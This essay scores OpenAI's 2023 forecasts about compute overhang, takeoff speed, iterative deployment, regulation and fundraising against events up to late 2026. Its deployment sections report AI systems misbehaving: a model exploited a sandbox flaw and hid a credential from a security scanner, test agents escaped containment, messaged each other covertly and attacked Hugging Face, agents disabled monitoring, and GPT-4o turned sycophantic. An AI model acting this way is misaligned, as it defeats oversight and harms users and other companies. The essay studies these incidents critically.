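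Waiting five years makes a jump much worse if everyone has stopped in the meantime, but milder if developers have kept scaling up. Altman's argument is therefore a decent one against a long halt during which chips accumulate, but a much weaker one for hurrying. In 2023, OpenAI's alternative to racing was to go somewhat slower while its rivals kept using the chips, which would have left little hardware idle, unlike a worldwide halt.

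A defender could say that the total number of chips in the world when AGI arrives is what matters, because each chip could help run more copies of it. That total will be larger later, whoever is using the chips now. Hadshar and Lintz, who set out the case for OpenAI's strategy in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, thought it plausible that the overhang was low compared with what it would become. On this argument, AGI is safer if it arrives while there are few chips. This is probably the best version of the argument, but it implies that the growth of the chip supply is itself the danger, so a lab that accepts it has a reason to want fewer chips made.

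Years of hurrying did not use up the available hardware. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025. If they could have obtained the rest, their combined compute would have been three to five times as large without anyone making a new chip.

### What a delay is worth

Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit focused on the dangers of advanced AI, commented on a draft of Altman's statement and later published his comments. He did not think releasing a series of weaker systems would smooth out the sharp changes he expected. The idea looked to him like a rationalization for continuing the enjoyable work of making AI more capable. He felt that Altman had reworded some passages to make room for other views without engaging much with the disagreements.

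Soares also thought safety research was so far behind that researchers would have many years of catching up to do if capabilities work stopped. If he is right, a halt would have a large benefit to weigh against the risk of a jump when it ends. Altman wrote in the same statement that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. On that view, researchers would soon run out of useful things to learn from old models during a halt. The two disagree mostly about how much safety work people can do on existing models, and less about the date of AGI than their conclusions suggest.

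### Lovely's objection

In February 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was in talks with the United Arab Emirates and other investors to raise up to $7 trillion to build more AI chips. The journalist Garrison Lovely responded the next day in Obsolete's *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*. A year earlier Altman had wanted AGI soon because there would be less spare compute, but now he wanted to create far more of it. Lovely predicted that Altman would not raise $7 trillion, but noted that even one percent of that would nearly double the previous year's spending on chipmaking equipment. Lovely wrote that if Altman had changed his mind about overhangs, it would be great to hear that from him.

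OpenAI's later building plans strengthen the objection. In January 2025 it announced Stargate, a venture with SoftBank, Oracle and other partners that planned to spend up to $500 billion on American data centers over four years. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a forum post, expected the one-gigawatt campus that Oracle and the developer Crusoe were building for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, to be complete in 2026. Data centers are a less clear case than chip factories, since a lab that outbids its rivals for existing chips doesn't add to the total supply. But orders this large give manufacturers a reason to expand.

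In online discussions of Lovely's article, some people replied that more chips need not mean a faster takeoff. One argument was that a stock of chips is dangerous only if it sits idle, because if each new chip goes straight into AI work, developers see the effect of every increase and can react. Demand does seem to absorb the supply. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models process, was growing much faster than the capacity to serve it. But busy chips are still available for training, because one that answers customers' questions today can train a new model next week.

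Another reply was that AI chips suit current neural networks and might run a radically different design badly, which would limit how useful they would be after a sudden discovery. This is true of some chips, but factories make the chips that are in demand, and extra supply also lowers the price of more flexible ones.

The best reply was that investors will spend heavily on chips as soon as AGI exists, so building some chips beforehand makes the increase more gradual. This holds only if AGI is close and the investment would happen anyway. Even then, more chips would be available on the day AGI arrives.

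A critic of these replies offered two thought experiments. If a century of technological progress happened overnight, AGI would arrive extremely early, and takeoff would be about as fast as anyone can imagine. If the whole human race slept for 20 years and its factories stopped too, AGI would arrive late, but takeoff would be no faster than before. So the speed of takeoff depends on which inputs build up before AGI arrives, not on how early it arrives. If a shortage of chips is holding AI back, someone who wants a slow takeoff should above all avoid relieving that shortage.

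OpenAI had ordinary reasons to want more chips, such as serving hundreds of millions of users and keeping up with rivals who were also building. Those reasons explain its conduct but don't make it consistent with the 2023 argument. OpenAI fails the test of conduct, at least if helping to finance a large expansion of the chip supply counts as hurrying to enlarge it.

### Coordination

Altman did not explain why short timelines would make coordination easier. A likely reason appears elsewhere in his statement, where he counted it as a gift that AGI would need huge amounts of compute, because then "the world will know who is working on it". A few giant projects can negotiate with one another more easily than hundreds of small ones, and governments can find them.

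A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy accepted that short timelines might help in principle, but thought the release of ChatGPT had greatly accelerated the race and made coordination worse. The commenter also wouldn't have been surprised if the whole argument was a rationalization of what Altman wanted to do anyway.

The labs have since coordinated to some extent. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement by Altman that the labs had agreed under the White House Accords to establish safety standards and best practices. By November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were also discussing joint limits on capability. Someone who agrees with Altman could argue that this was possible because only a few companies lead the field, while someone who disagrees could object that it came after years of racing, with little time left. Nobody knows how well a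 different group of labs would have cooperated ten years later, so the forecast cannot be scored.

### The recent pace of progress

In 2023 Altman told the *New York Times* that takeoff would be "very slow". In January 2025, the month of the Stargate announcement, he said that he thought a fast takeoff was more likely than he had a couple of years earlier. Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world "not prepared" as AGI feels close* (2026) reports that at an event in New Delhi in February 2026, he described progress inside the leading labs as faster and more disruptive than he had anticipated. He called the pace "stressful and anxiety-inducing", which is consistent with his having wanted a slow takeoff for safety reasons.

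"Faster than expected" can mean that AGI will arrive sooner or that AI will improve more quickly once it does. Altman had hoped that AGI would arrive sooner and that AI would then improve more slowly. Most of the evidence from 2026 concerns progress before anything that everyone would call AGI, so it is only indirect evidence about takeoff speed.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before the later training that turns it into an assistant, so lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), written for the evaluation organization METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to these results. In their fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February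 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If the losses are in natural logarithms, the probability that a typical model gave to the correct next token rose by about 2 percent a year in the first period and about 17 percent a year in the second.

There are several reasons for caution. The test text was a small amount of OpenAI's own code. OpenAI also changed how its models split text into tokens during the period, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures don't correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the graph was an artifact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubted it. Two broader indexes of capability show no matching break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. METR tentatively explains this mismatch by suggesting that models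 differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning, and that pretraining loss does not capture this difference.

Progress at Anthropic has sped up as well. METR spent 11 weeks there and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 times when other labs' models are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

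*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much more work researchers would have to do to double the pace of AI progress. A model's capability depends on both its training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Improving them takes both labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labor, so researchers would have to get through four to nine times as much work. Cotra raised this to about ten times, because the easiest discoveries run out sooner when people make them faster. If the effect compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, which would be a fast takeoff on almost any definition.

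The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. In nostalgebraist's view, Anthropic may have benefited from the same technique a year later, in which case there was no second acceleration for AI-assisted research to explain. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found a speed-up around the arrival of reasoning models on three of its four measures. On the fourth, where models get few attempts and no outside tools, it found none.

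Most of the improvement seems to have come from better algorithms. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years, and that the company trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations. Ho and colleagues estimated a sixfold annual gain, which is higher than the three- to fourfold gains in the older estimates collected in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16- to 60-fold, but this figure is for the falling cost of matching an ability that another developer has already reached.

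This complicates the overhang argument. If algorithms drive progress, a shortage of chips does less to keep takeoff slow than Altman assumed. But a better algorithm can run on all the suitable chips that already exist. A sixfold gain in efficiency is therefore like having six times as many chips, and a sudden discovery can do more when there are more chips. According to Kaplan, compute also remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

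### Why fast progress does not refute the argument

Suppose AI takes two years to go from human ability to far beyond it. That would be faster than Altman predicted in 2023, but his argument for building AGI early could still be right, because the same transition might have taken six months with a later start and more chips. A slow takeoff would not confirm the argument either, because we could not observe how fast progress would have been if AGI had been built later.

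Smaller delays offer some evidence, and OpenAI may have had one. Mowshowitz observes that its pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) thinks OpenAI spent two of those years failing to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research all at once and took advantage of a compute overhang. gw doesn't claim this is definitely true, but treats it as the default explanation.

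If gw is right, this would be a small example of the jump that Altman warned about. The sevenfold acceleration would also be less alarming, because the slow period it is measured against includes the stall. Since 2022, the loss has fallen by an average of a little under 0.05 a year, and the recent rate is only three to four times that. Progress should slow again once the lab has caught up, perhaps during 2027, if it is using up an overhang, but not if its models are speeding up its research.

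But the stall affected only one company. Its rivals kept working, and the broader indexes show no jump in 2026. That fits the middle row of the table above better than the last row. When one lab falls behind and then catches up, the pace of progress across the field may hardly change.

Lifting American restrictions on selling chips to China could provide another test. If Chinese labs then got several times as much compute within a few months, researchers could see whether the labs' models improved suddenly or gradually.

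The history of AI is mixed evidence for this claim. The compute used to train models grew about a hundred-millionfold between 2010 and early 2024, by Obsolete's figure, far more than chips improved. So there was an enormous overhang, or room to scale up, in 2010. Developers took well over a decade to use it because they had to raise the money and learn how to make thousands of chips work together. Developers who started after a halt would already know much of this, and might move faster.

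Other technologies have also had long gaps. The Empire State Building, finished in 1931, remained the world's tallest building for almost 40 years while materials and construction methods improved. The World Trade Center tower that overtook it was only about 9 percent taller. But cost and demand probably limited the height of buildings more than engineering did, and AI developers show no sign of wanting only slightly better models. A useful study would measure how quickly many technologies returned to their old trends after such gaps. Researchers would have to choose the cases before looking at the results, because gaps that ended in sudden jumps are easier to remember than those that didn't.

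### Scorecard

| Implied forecast | Resolution criterion | Verdict | Timing | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023: building AGI earlier will make takeoff slower | Comparison with a later start | Cannot be scored | No date given | None |
| OpenAI, 2023: building AGI earlier will make coordination easier | Comparison with a later start | Cannot be scored | Labs were still discussing joint limits in December 2026 | None |
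| Altman, 2023: takeoff will be very slow | Time from roughly human ability to far beyond it | Cannot be scored | Takeoff is not over; Altman thought a fast one more likely by January 2025 | None |
| Test of conduct: OpenAI will not hurry to enlarge the supply of chips | No major role in financing new chips or data centers by December 2026 | Did not come true | Reported chip talks in February 2024; Stargate in January 2025 | None, since OpenAI decides |

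## The claim that early release would give society time to adapt

OpenAI argued for letting the public use each new system early because people prepare better for a technology they have already tried. This argument was simpler than its case for building AGI soon, which depended on guesses about computer chips. Under its policy of iterative deployment, OpenAI releases successive systems early so that it can learn from their use and society can adjust. In March 2025, OpenAI explained why it no longer withheld models as it had withheld GPT-2, writing that if AI improves steadily, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

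The fullest version of the argument is in the main text of Altman's 2023 statement. A gradual transition, OpenAI wrote there, "gives people, policymakers, and institutions time to understand what's happening", to adapt the economy and "to put regulation in place". People could work out together what they wanted from AI "while the stakes are relatively low". The argument relies on four forecasts:

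- OpenAI would learn things from use that it could not learn in private.
- People and institutions would come to understand the technology.
- Governments would put regulation in place.
- All of this would happen while the stakes were relatively low.

"Gives time" is hard to score because time passes whether or not anyone uses it. But a lab would have had little reason to give governments and schools time that it expected them to waste. The weakest reading that still justifies early release is that society would make substantial progress in adapting before AI became seriously dangerous.

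OpenAI gave no date for that, but its own safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, provides one. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that on August 7, 2026, almost three and a half years after Altman's statement, the company determined that a forthcoming model called Astra might have "Critical" hacking ability, the level above "High". That date is a fair deadline because OpenAI chose the threshold itself. OpenAI did not use "expect" or a similar verb for any of the four forecasts, so they get verdicts but no Brier scores.

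OpenAI also said it would "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment" if the downsides of releasing models came to outweigh the benefits. Its examples of downsides were helping malicious people, disrupting society and the economy, and "accelerating an unsafe race". It did not say how anyone would know when the downsides had become greater than the benefits.

### From "time to co-evolve" to "resilience"

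Altman repeated the argument two years later in *Three Observations* (2025), writing that one reason for launching products "early and often" was to give society and the technology "time to co-evolve". He expected daily life to change little in the short run, with people spending their time in 2025 mostly as they had in 2024.

That November, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) added an exception. If AI spreads like the printing press or the internet, it said, society will have a chance to adapt and ordinary policy should work. But superintelligence might develop at unprecedented speed. Society might then be unable to adapt in the "normal way", and OpenAI did not expect typical regulation to do much in that case either. In both cases it wanted an "AI resilience ecosystem", like the standards, monitoring systems and emergency teams used in cybersecurity.

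By 2026 the OpenAI Foundation was completing more than $130 million in grants for resilience. OpenAI's early team had thought a good outcome depended primarily on technical alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, written for the Foundation, Zaremba says alignment is now "only one part of the puzzle", and that society also needs independent research, public infrastructure and new fields of expertise. Zaremba's main comparison is electricity, which electrocuted workers and bystanders during the decades it took cities to get insulated wires, circuit breakers and safety codes.

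In *Built for broad benefit* (June 2026), Altman and Pachocki went further and said they wanted an international organization that could make it possible to slow the most advanced AI development when needed, "so societal resilience, safety, and alignment can keep pace".

This is a sensible revision, but it weakens the original argument. In 2023, early release was supposed to give society time to adapt. Three years later, OpenAI's leaders thought that somebody also had to pay for the adaptation, and that the world might need a way to get more time than early release had given it.

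### What OpenAI learned from use

OpenAI's 2022 review of GPT-3 showed that real misuse differed from what the company had feared. The best-documented later case involves sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them when it shouldn't.

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had recognized the problem by Sunday, April 27, and changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

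OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The update combined several changes that had each looked useful. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had given a thumbs-up, and users tend to like agreement. Together the changes seem to have weakened the main training signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The model did well on the standard tests, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the small group of users who tried it liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

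Public use revealed, within three days, a failure that the formal tests had missed. The episode is weaker evidence that OpenAI could not have learned this in private. Its own testers had noticed something, and two of the remedies it adopted, a test for sycophancy and a trial phase for volunteers, might have caught the problem before it reached hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI also learned how many people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. That is harder to learn without a public release, because it depends on how the public chooses to use the product.

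OpenAI cites a second episode as evidence for iterative deployment, although the public had no part in it. In 2026 some of its employees were using a model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. During one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to the company's internal chat, but the instructions for the public contest it was working on were to post them to GitHub, a website for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results to GitHub. In another case it disguised a password-like credential so that a security scanner would not recognize it.

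OpenAI paused the model, turned the failures into new tests, added a monitor that looks at whole sequences of actions instead of single steps, and then gave employees limited access again. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) concludes that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". It did show the value of starting small and watching closely, but a lab that never released anything could have learned the same lessons from its own staff. Society had no access to the model, so it could not adapt to it.

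The third piece of evidence is a method for finding such failures before release. In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI researchers took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last answer and had the new model write its own. They counted how often the new answers went wrong. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations, after removing identifying details. Before the release of one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, they recorded their predictions for 20 kinds of bad behavior, and they later compared these with what happened after release.

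Across the releases the OpenAI researchers studied, the typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5. For a fault that occurred 10 times in 100,000 messages, the method might have predicted 15. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the method got the direction of change right 92 percent of the time. The method would also have caught the one new kind of misbehavior in the ChatGPT traffic they studied, in which a model used its web browser as a calculator and presented this as a search.

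These are much better forecasts than labs usually make about society, with numbers, a date and a published result. They also count against the strong form of OpenAI's claim, since the method lets a lab learn in private some of what it once could learn only from a public release. Yet the method needs real conversations, so each release provides test material for the next. When the researchers used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, their average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. This suggests that a lab without users of its own could get part of the benefit, though it would still rely on conversations with a chatbot that someone else had released.

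Rare failures will still get through. A fault that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of one million. If a billion people each have ten conversations a week, the fault will occur about a thousand times a week.

The forecast that OpenAI would learn from use came true. Whether it could have learned as much from larger private trials is a counterfactual question. OpenAI's own evidence suggests it could have learned a good deal, though probably less about how people would come to depend on its products.

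### How far law lagged behind capability

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. In 2023, legislators added duties for the makers of the most capable general-purpose models. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission was due to gain the power to enforce them a year later. In the United States, California passed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025.

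GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and is a convenient starting point, because by then any legislator could see what the technology did.

| Jurisdiction | First binding safety rules aimed at the most capable models | Time after GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | August 2025 | 29 months |
| California | January 2026 | 34 months |
| US Congress | None by December 2026 | 45 months so far |

The first European rules followed GPT-4 quickly by the standards of earlier technologies. Altman and Pachocki use cars as their example of resilience, and the first federal rule requiring seat belts in new American cars took effect in 1968, sixty years after Ford introduced the Model T. But AI has become several times more capable every year, which cars did not. Between GPT-4 and the European rules, it went from answering questions to working on its own for hours.

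A federal law would also need time to take effect. If Congress passed one in December 2026 and gave regulators and companies 18 months to prepare, its rules would not start until the middle of 2028.

The laws that did exist had gaps where the danger appeared. In August 2026, after its agents had broken into another company, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor their models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the internal model that carried out most of the breach.

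OpenAI also had some influence on whether its forecast came true. In November 2025 it argued that most developers, and almost all uses of AI at the time, should face "minimal additional regulatory burdens", and that AI should not be subject to a patchwork of 50 state laws. This is compatible with wanting strict rules for superintelligence, which OpenAI discussed separately. But if a company cites future regulation as a reason to release products early, scoring its forecast should include noting its opposition to some of that regulation.

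The forecast partly came true. Some rules were in force before the August 2026 deadline, but they missed important risks, and there was no federal law.

### Whether people have adapted

People have certainly had the chance to try AI. ChatGPT alone has more than a billion weekly users. Understanding is harder to measure, and OpenAI's own assessment was poor. In November 2025 OpenAI wrote that most of the world still thought of AI as chatbots and better search, and that the gap between how most people used it and what it could do was "immense". Three months later Altman said that the world was not prepared. (A company that sells AI does have a reason to think people should use more of it.)

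A few years of practice should have helped with entry-level work and young people's use of chatbots, but it is hard to tell whether it did. For example, a survey that found more loneliness among teenagers who talk to AI companions could not show whether the companions make teenagers lonely or lonely teenagers seek them out. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same teenagers over time or give only some of them access.

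Use spread much faster than protections for users. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards for users aged 13 to 17, in August 2026, almost four years after ChatGPT. By then Florida had sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiding serious risks to the public, including children. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's Office calls the case the first state-led lawsuit against the company. By mid-November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm they attribute to its chatbots. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children and would keep improving them.

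Lawsuits are a form of adaptation, since courts often deal with new products before legislatures do. But they are a bad way to find out how a product affects children, because they usually come after alleged harm. Zaremba wrote in 2026 that society still needs stronger evidence on how AI affects young people, and listed independent research on this as the Foundation's initial focus. Teenagers had by then been using chatbots for more than three years.

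OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that AI's effect on jobs had been hard to anticipate, partly because AI's strengths and weaknesses differ so much from people's. It recommended measuring what happens in practice. In 2026, about a week before Zaremba's essay, the OpenAI Foundation announced a program on jobs and the economy, which it hoped would help people understand what work will mean to future generations.

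Early release has let people see that AI can write code, but knowing this isn't enough for them to decide how to adapt. A student who avoids programming for this reason may be right, or may graduate into a shortage of people who can supervise AI. A useful study would compare beginners' hiring and wages in jobs AI can largely do with those in jobs it can't.

The prediction that people and institutions would come to understand AI partly came true. Many people now have first-hand experience of AI, but institutions have often reacted to its effects instead of preparing for them.

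### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills in a sandbox. The agents, autonomous copies of these models, escaped the sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. About 700 agents attacked the platform for roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's summary of the complaint California later filed, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

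The agents attacked another company, without being told to, while looking for the answers to their test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that those tasks accounted for 93 percent of the ones the agents discussed with each other. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they had found a way to leave messages, which they used to share discoveries and divide up the work. Some refused to join in. A few wrote that the attack was wrong, and at least one tried to stop the transfer of private data.

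Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests, according to KQED. The damage was modest given how much access the agents had. They reached five customer datasets, and Hugging Face found no effect on its other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done.

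The incident is a problem for the case for iterative deployment because the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and it had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. When OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software, the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI presumably developed some of those protections over years of serving the public, which supports the forecast about learning. But releasing weaker models early does little to protect people from a stronger model that escapes before release.

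OpenAI also missed chances to learn from its own experience. In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI had tools that monitor a model's written reasoning but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that the version of the tools it was using by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

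OpenAI also published its favorable account of the long-running model at an unfortunate time, on July 20, the day its investigators connected the break-in to OpenAI's own agents. The company wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since employees got that model back. This may well be true, but the statement covered one carefully watched use of AI inside a company where other agents were running with much less supervision.

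OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also extended its monitoring, which it estimated would use about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this may be the first public example of a leading lab slowing a model because of concerns about hacking. OpenAI had promised in 2023 to change its plans for releasing models if the risks grew. This change was real but limited, and the public was using Astra by the autumn.

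On November 16 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for misleading and endangering the public. He wants a court to order changes in how the company develops AI, impose penalties, and make it surrender any profits from the alleged violations. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singled the company out for a problem every major lab has found, and pointed to the reports it had published (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta also cited OpenAI's report in early October, more than two months after the Hugging Face break-in, that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

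Two of the state's allegations bear directly on the forecasts. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) quotes the state's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". If that is right, OpenAI did not need a real break-in to learn the lesson. The state also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 to the public. If so, the public could not adapt to the incidents it hadn't heard about. No court has ruled on either allegation.

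The forecast that the stakes would be "relatively low" in the meantime also partly came true: there was a low-stakes period, but it ended too early. Someone defending OpenAI could argue that the stakes are still low compared with those of superintelligence. They were never low for the families in the state lawsuits, which allege that ChatGPT coached people to kill themselves. A reader in 2023 would probably have taken the phrase to mean that mistakes would be small enough to correct, and that this would last until the main rules were in place. Mistakes mostly did stay that small until the middle of 2026. But by August OpenAI had a possibly Critical model and had already had one serious escape, while Congress had passed no law on advanced AI.

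### Did early release gain time or use it up?

The case for OpenAI is that if labs had developed GPT-4 and its successors in secret, legislators, teachers and parents would have met much more powerful systems with no practice. Public use also created the demand for rules. European legislators drafted duties for general-purpose models after they had seen from ChatGPT what such models could do. China, where OpenAI never offered ChatGPT, had binding rules for public generative AI services by August 2023, though these dealt largely with content. The July break-in shows how little outsiders know about models that only a lab's own staff can see.

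The main objection is that ChatGPT's success also drew rivals and investors into a race, so dangerous systems arrived sooner. Astral Codex Ten calls this "burning timeline", meaning using up the years left before superintelligence. OpenAI's answer, as the blog reconstructs it, is that researchers and governments prepare better in a year with real AI systems to think about, such as chatbots, than in a year of theory.

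The two sides disagree about whether early release gave society more time to prepare than the resulting race took away. Suppose early release made society start preparing three years sooner, and the race brought dangerous models two years closer. Society then gained a year, though it would have lost one if the numbers were swapped. A year of better preparation could make up for some lost time, but only if people use it.

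The two numbers are also connected, because both depend on how far ahead OpenAI was. If other labs were about to release similar chatbots, OpenAI brought public awareness forward by only a few months and added little to the race. If it was far ahead, its release had a larger effect on both. So neither side can assume that OpenAI's choice had a large effect on the number that supports its argument and almost none on the other.

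Comparing countries could settle part of this question. Where people got good chatbots later, researchers could check whether schools and regulators also reacted later, or learned from countries that went first. But the comparison couldn't show how early release affected the race between labs, because labs everywhere responded to ChatGPT at the same time.

OpenAI's business interest doesn't help decide the matter either. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* remarks that learning from products in use "aligns well with their commercial strategy". That is true, but a company that wanted only revenue would also have released its models early. The slowdown of August 2026 is more informative because it cost OpenAI money and delayed its research, though OpenAI had just had a very public failure and had strong reasons to look careful.

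### Scorecard

| Implied forecast, 2023 | Resolution criterion | Verdict | Timing | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI will learn from use what its tests miss | A documented failure that release tests missed and use revealed | Came true | April 2025, within three days of the GPT-4o update | None |
| It could not have learned this in private | Comparison with much larger private trials | Cannot be scored | Simulation found some failures before release by 2026 | None |
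| People and institutions will come to understand AI | OpenAI's own assessments and institutions' responses by late 2026 | Partly came true | OpenAI still saw an "immense" gap in November 2025 | None |
| Governments will put regulation in place | Binding rules that cover the most capable models by August 7, 2026 | Partly came true | EU in August 2025, California in January 2026; no federal law by December 2026 | None |
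| The stakes will stay relatively low while this happens | No serious loss of control or possibly Critical model before the main rules are in force | Partly came true | Held until about July 2026 | None |
| Early release will leave society better prepared than secrecy | Comparison with a world in which labs kept their models private | Cannot be scored | None | None |

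## The claim that OpenAI had to restructure to raise capital

Both times OpenAI changed its legal form, it said the old form could not raise enough money. It gave this reason in 2019, when it created the capped-profit company, and in December 2024, when its board proposed a public benefit corporation. OpenAI completed a modified version of the 2024 plan in October 2025. Funding rounds have dates and dollar amounts, so this reason is easier to check than a forecast about takeoff or how society will adapt, although part of it is counterfactual.

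### Donations and the first change

According to a short company history by OpenAI (2024), it raised $137 million in cash as a nonprofit, less than a third of it from Elon Musk, and received at least $100 million in computing credits and discounts from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. In 2019 it estimated that building AGI would take roughly $10 billion, about forty times the cash and credits combined.

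When OpenAI (2019) announced its capped-profit company in March, it had around 100 employees and wrote that it would need to invest "billions of dollars in upcoming years". In October, Altman said the lab would "need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised, probably". *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised* (Vanian, 2019) compared this with the United Way, a charity that says it raises $4.6 billion a year. If Altman meant $10 billion, he was exaggerating, since the United Way raises that much in a little over two years. But people who give to local causes every year would not necessarily fund a research lab's supercomputers.

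Musk, who later sued over OpenAI's restructuring, agreed about the cost at the time. In a December 2018 email that OpenAI has since published, he told its leaders that the lab needed billions of dollars a year. So the forecast had a reasonable basis, which is the test the Takeover Panel applied to Kraft. Nonprofits can also borrow money and sell services, as hospitals and universities do, but lenders usually want to see income first, and OpenAI had no products to sell.

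The forecast that donations would fall short is counterfactual and cannot be scored, but it is very likely correct. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single round, more than 26 times the United Way's annual income.

The capped-profit company raised capital, as OpenAI had designed it to. Microsoft alone had invested more than $13 billion by the autumn of 2025, according to The Decoder, which is more than OpenAI had thought it needed in total. But OpenAI had underestimated how much it would need. "We once again need to raise more capital than we'd imagined," the board wrote in December 2024. Five months later, Altman wrote in a published letter that the company would need hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually need trillions (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's leaders revised their figure in public, unlike the directors of the French canal company in Panama.

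In 2019, OpenAI also hoped to wait until it had built safe AGI to work out how to make money. But OpenAI later explained that by 2020 it had to show its technology could earn revenue before anyone would invest more, so it built its first product. Although investors' returns were limited, they still wanted evidence that they would get them.

### Who controls, who profits and what is capped

Under the 2019 rules, the nonprofit's board controlled the company, whose obligation to OpenAI's charter came before investors' returns. Investors signed papers that opened with a large purple box warning them of this. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

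The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in. If someone invested $1 million and their share of the profits came to $150 million, they would receive $100 million and the nonprofit would get the other $50 million. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds.

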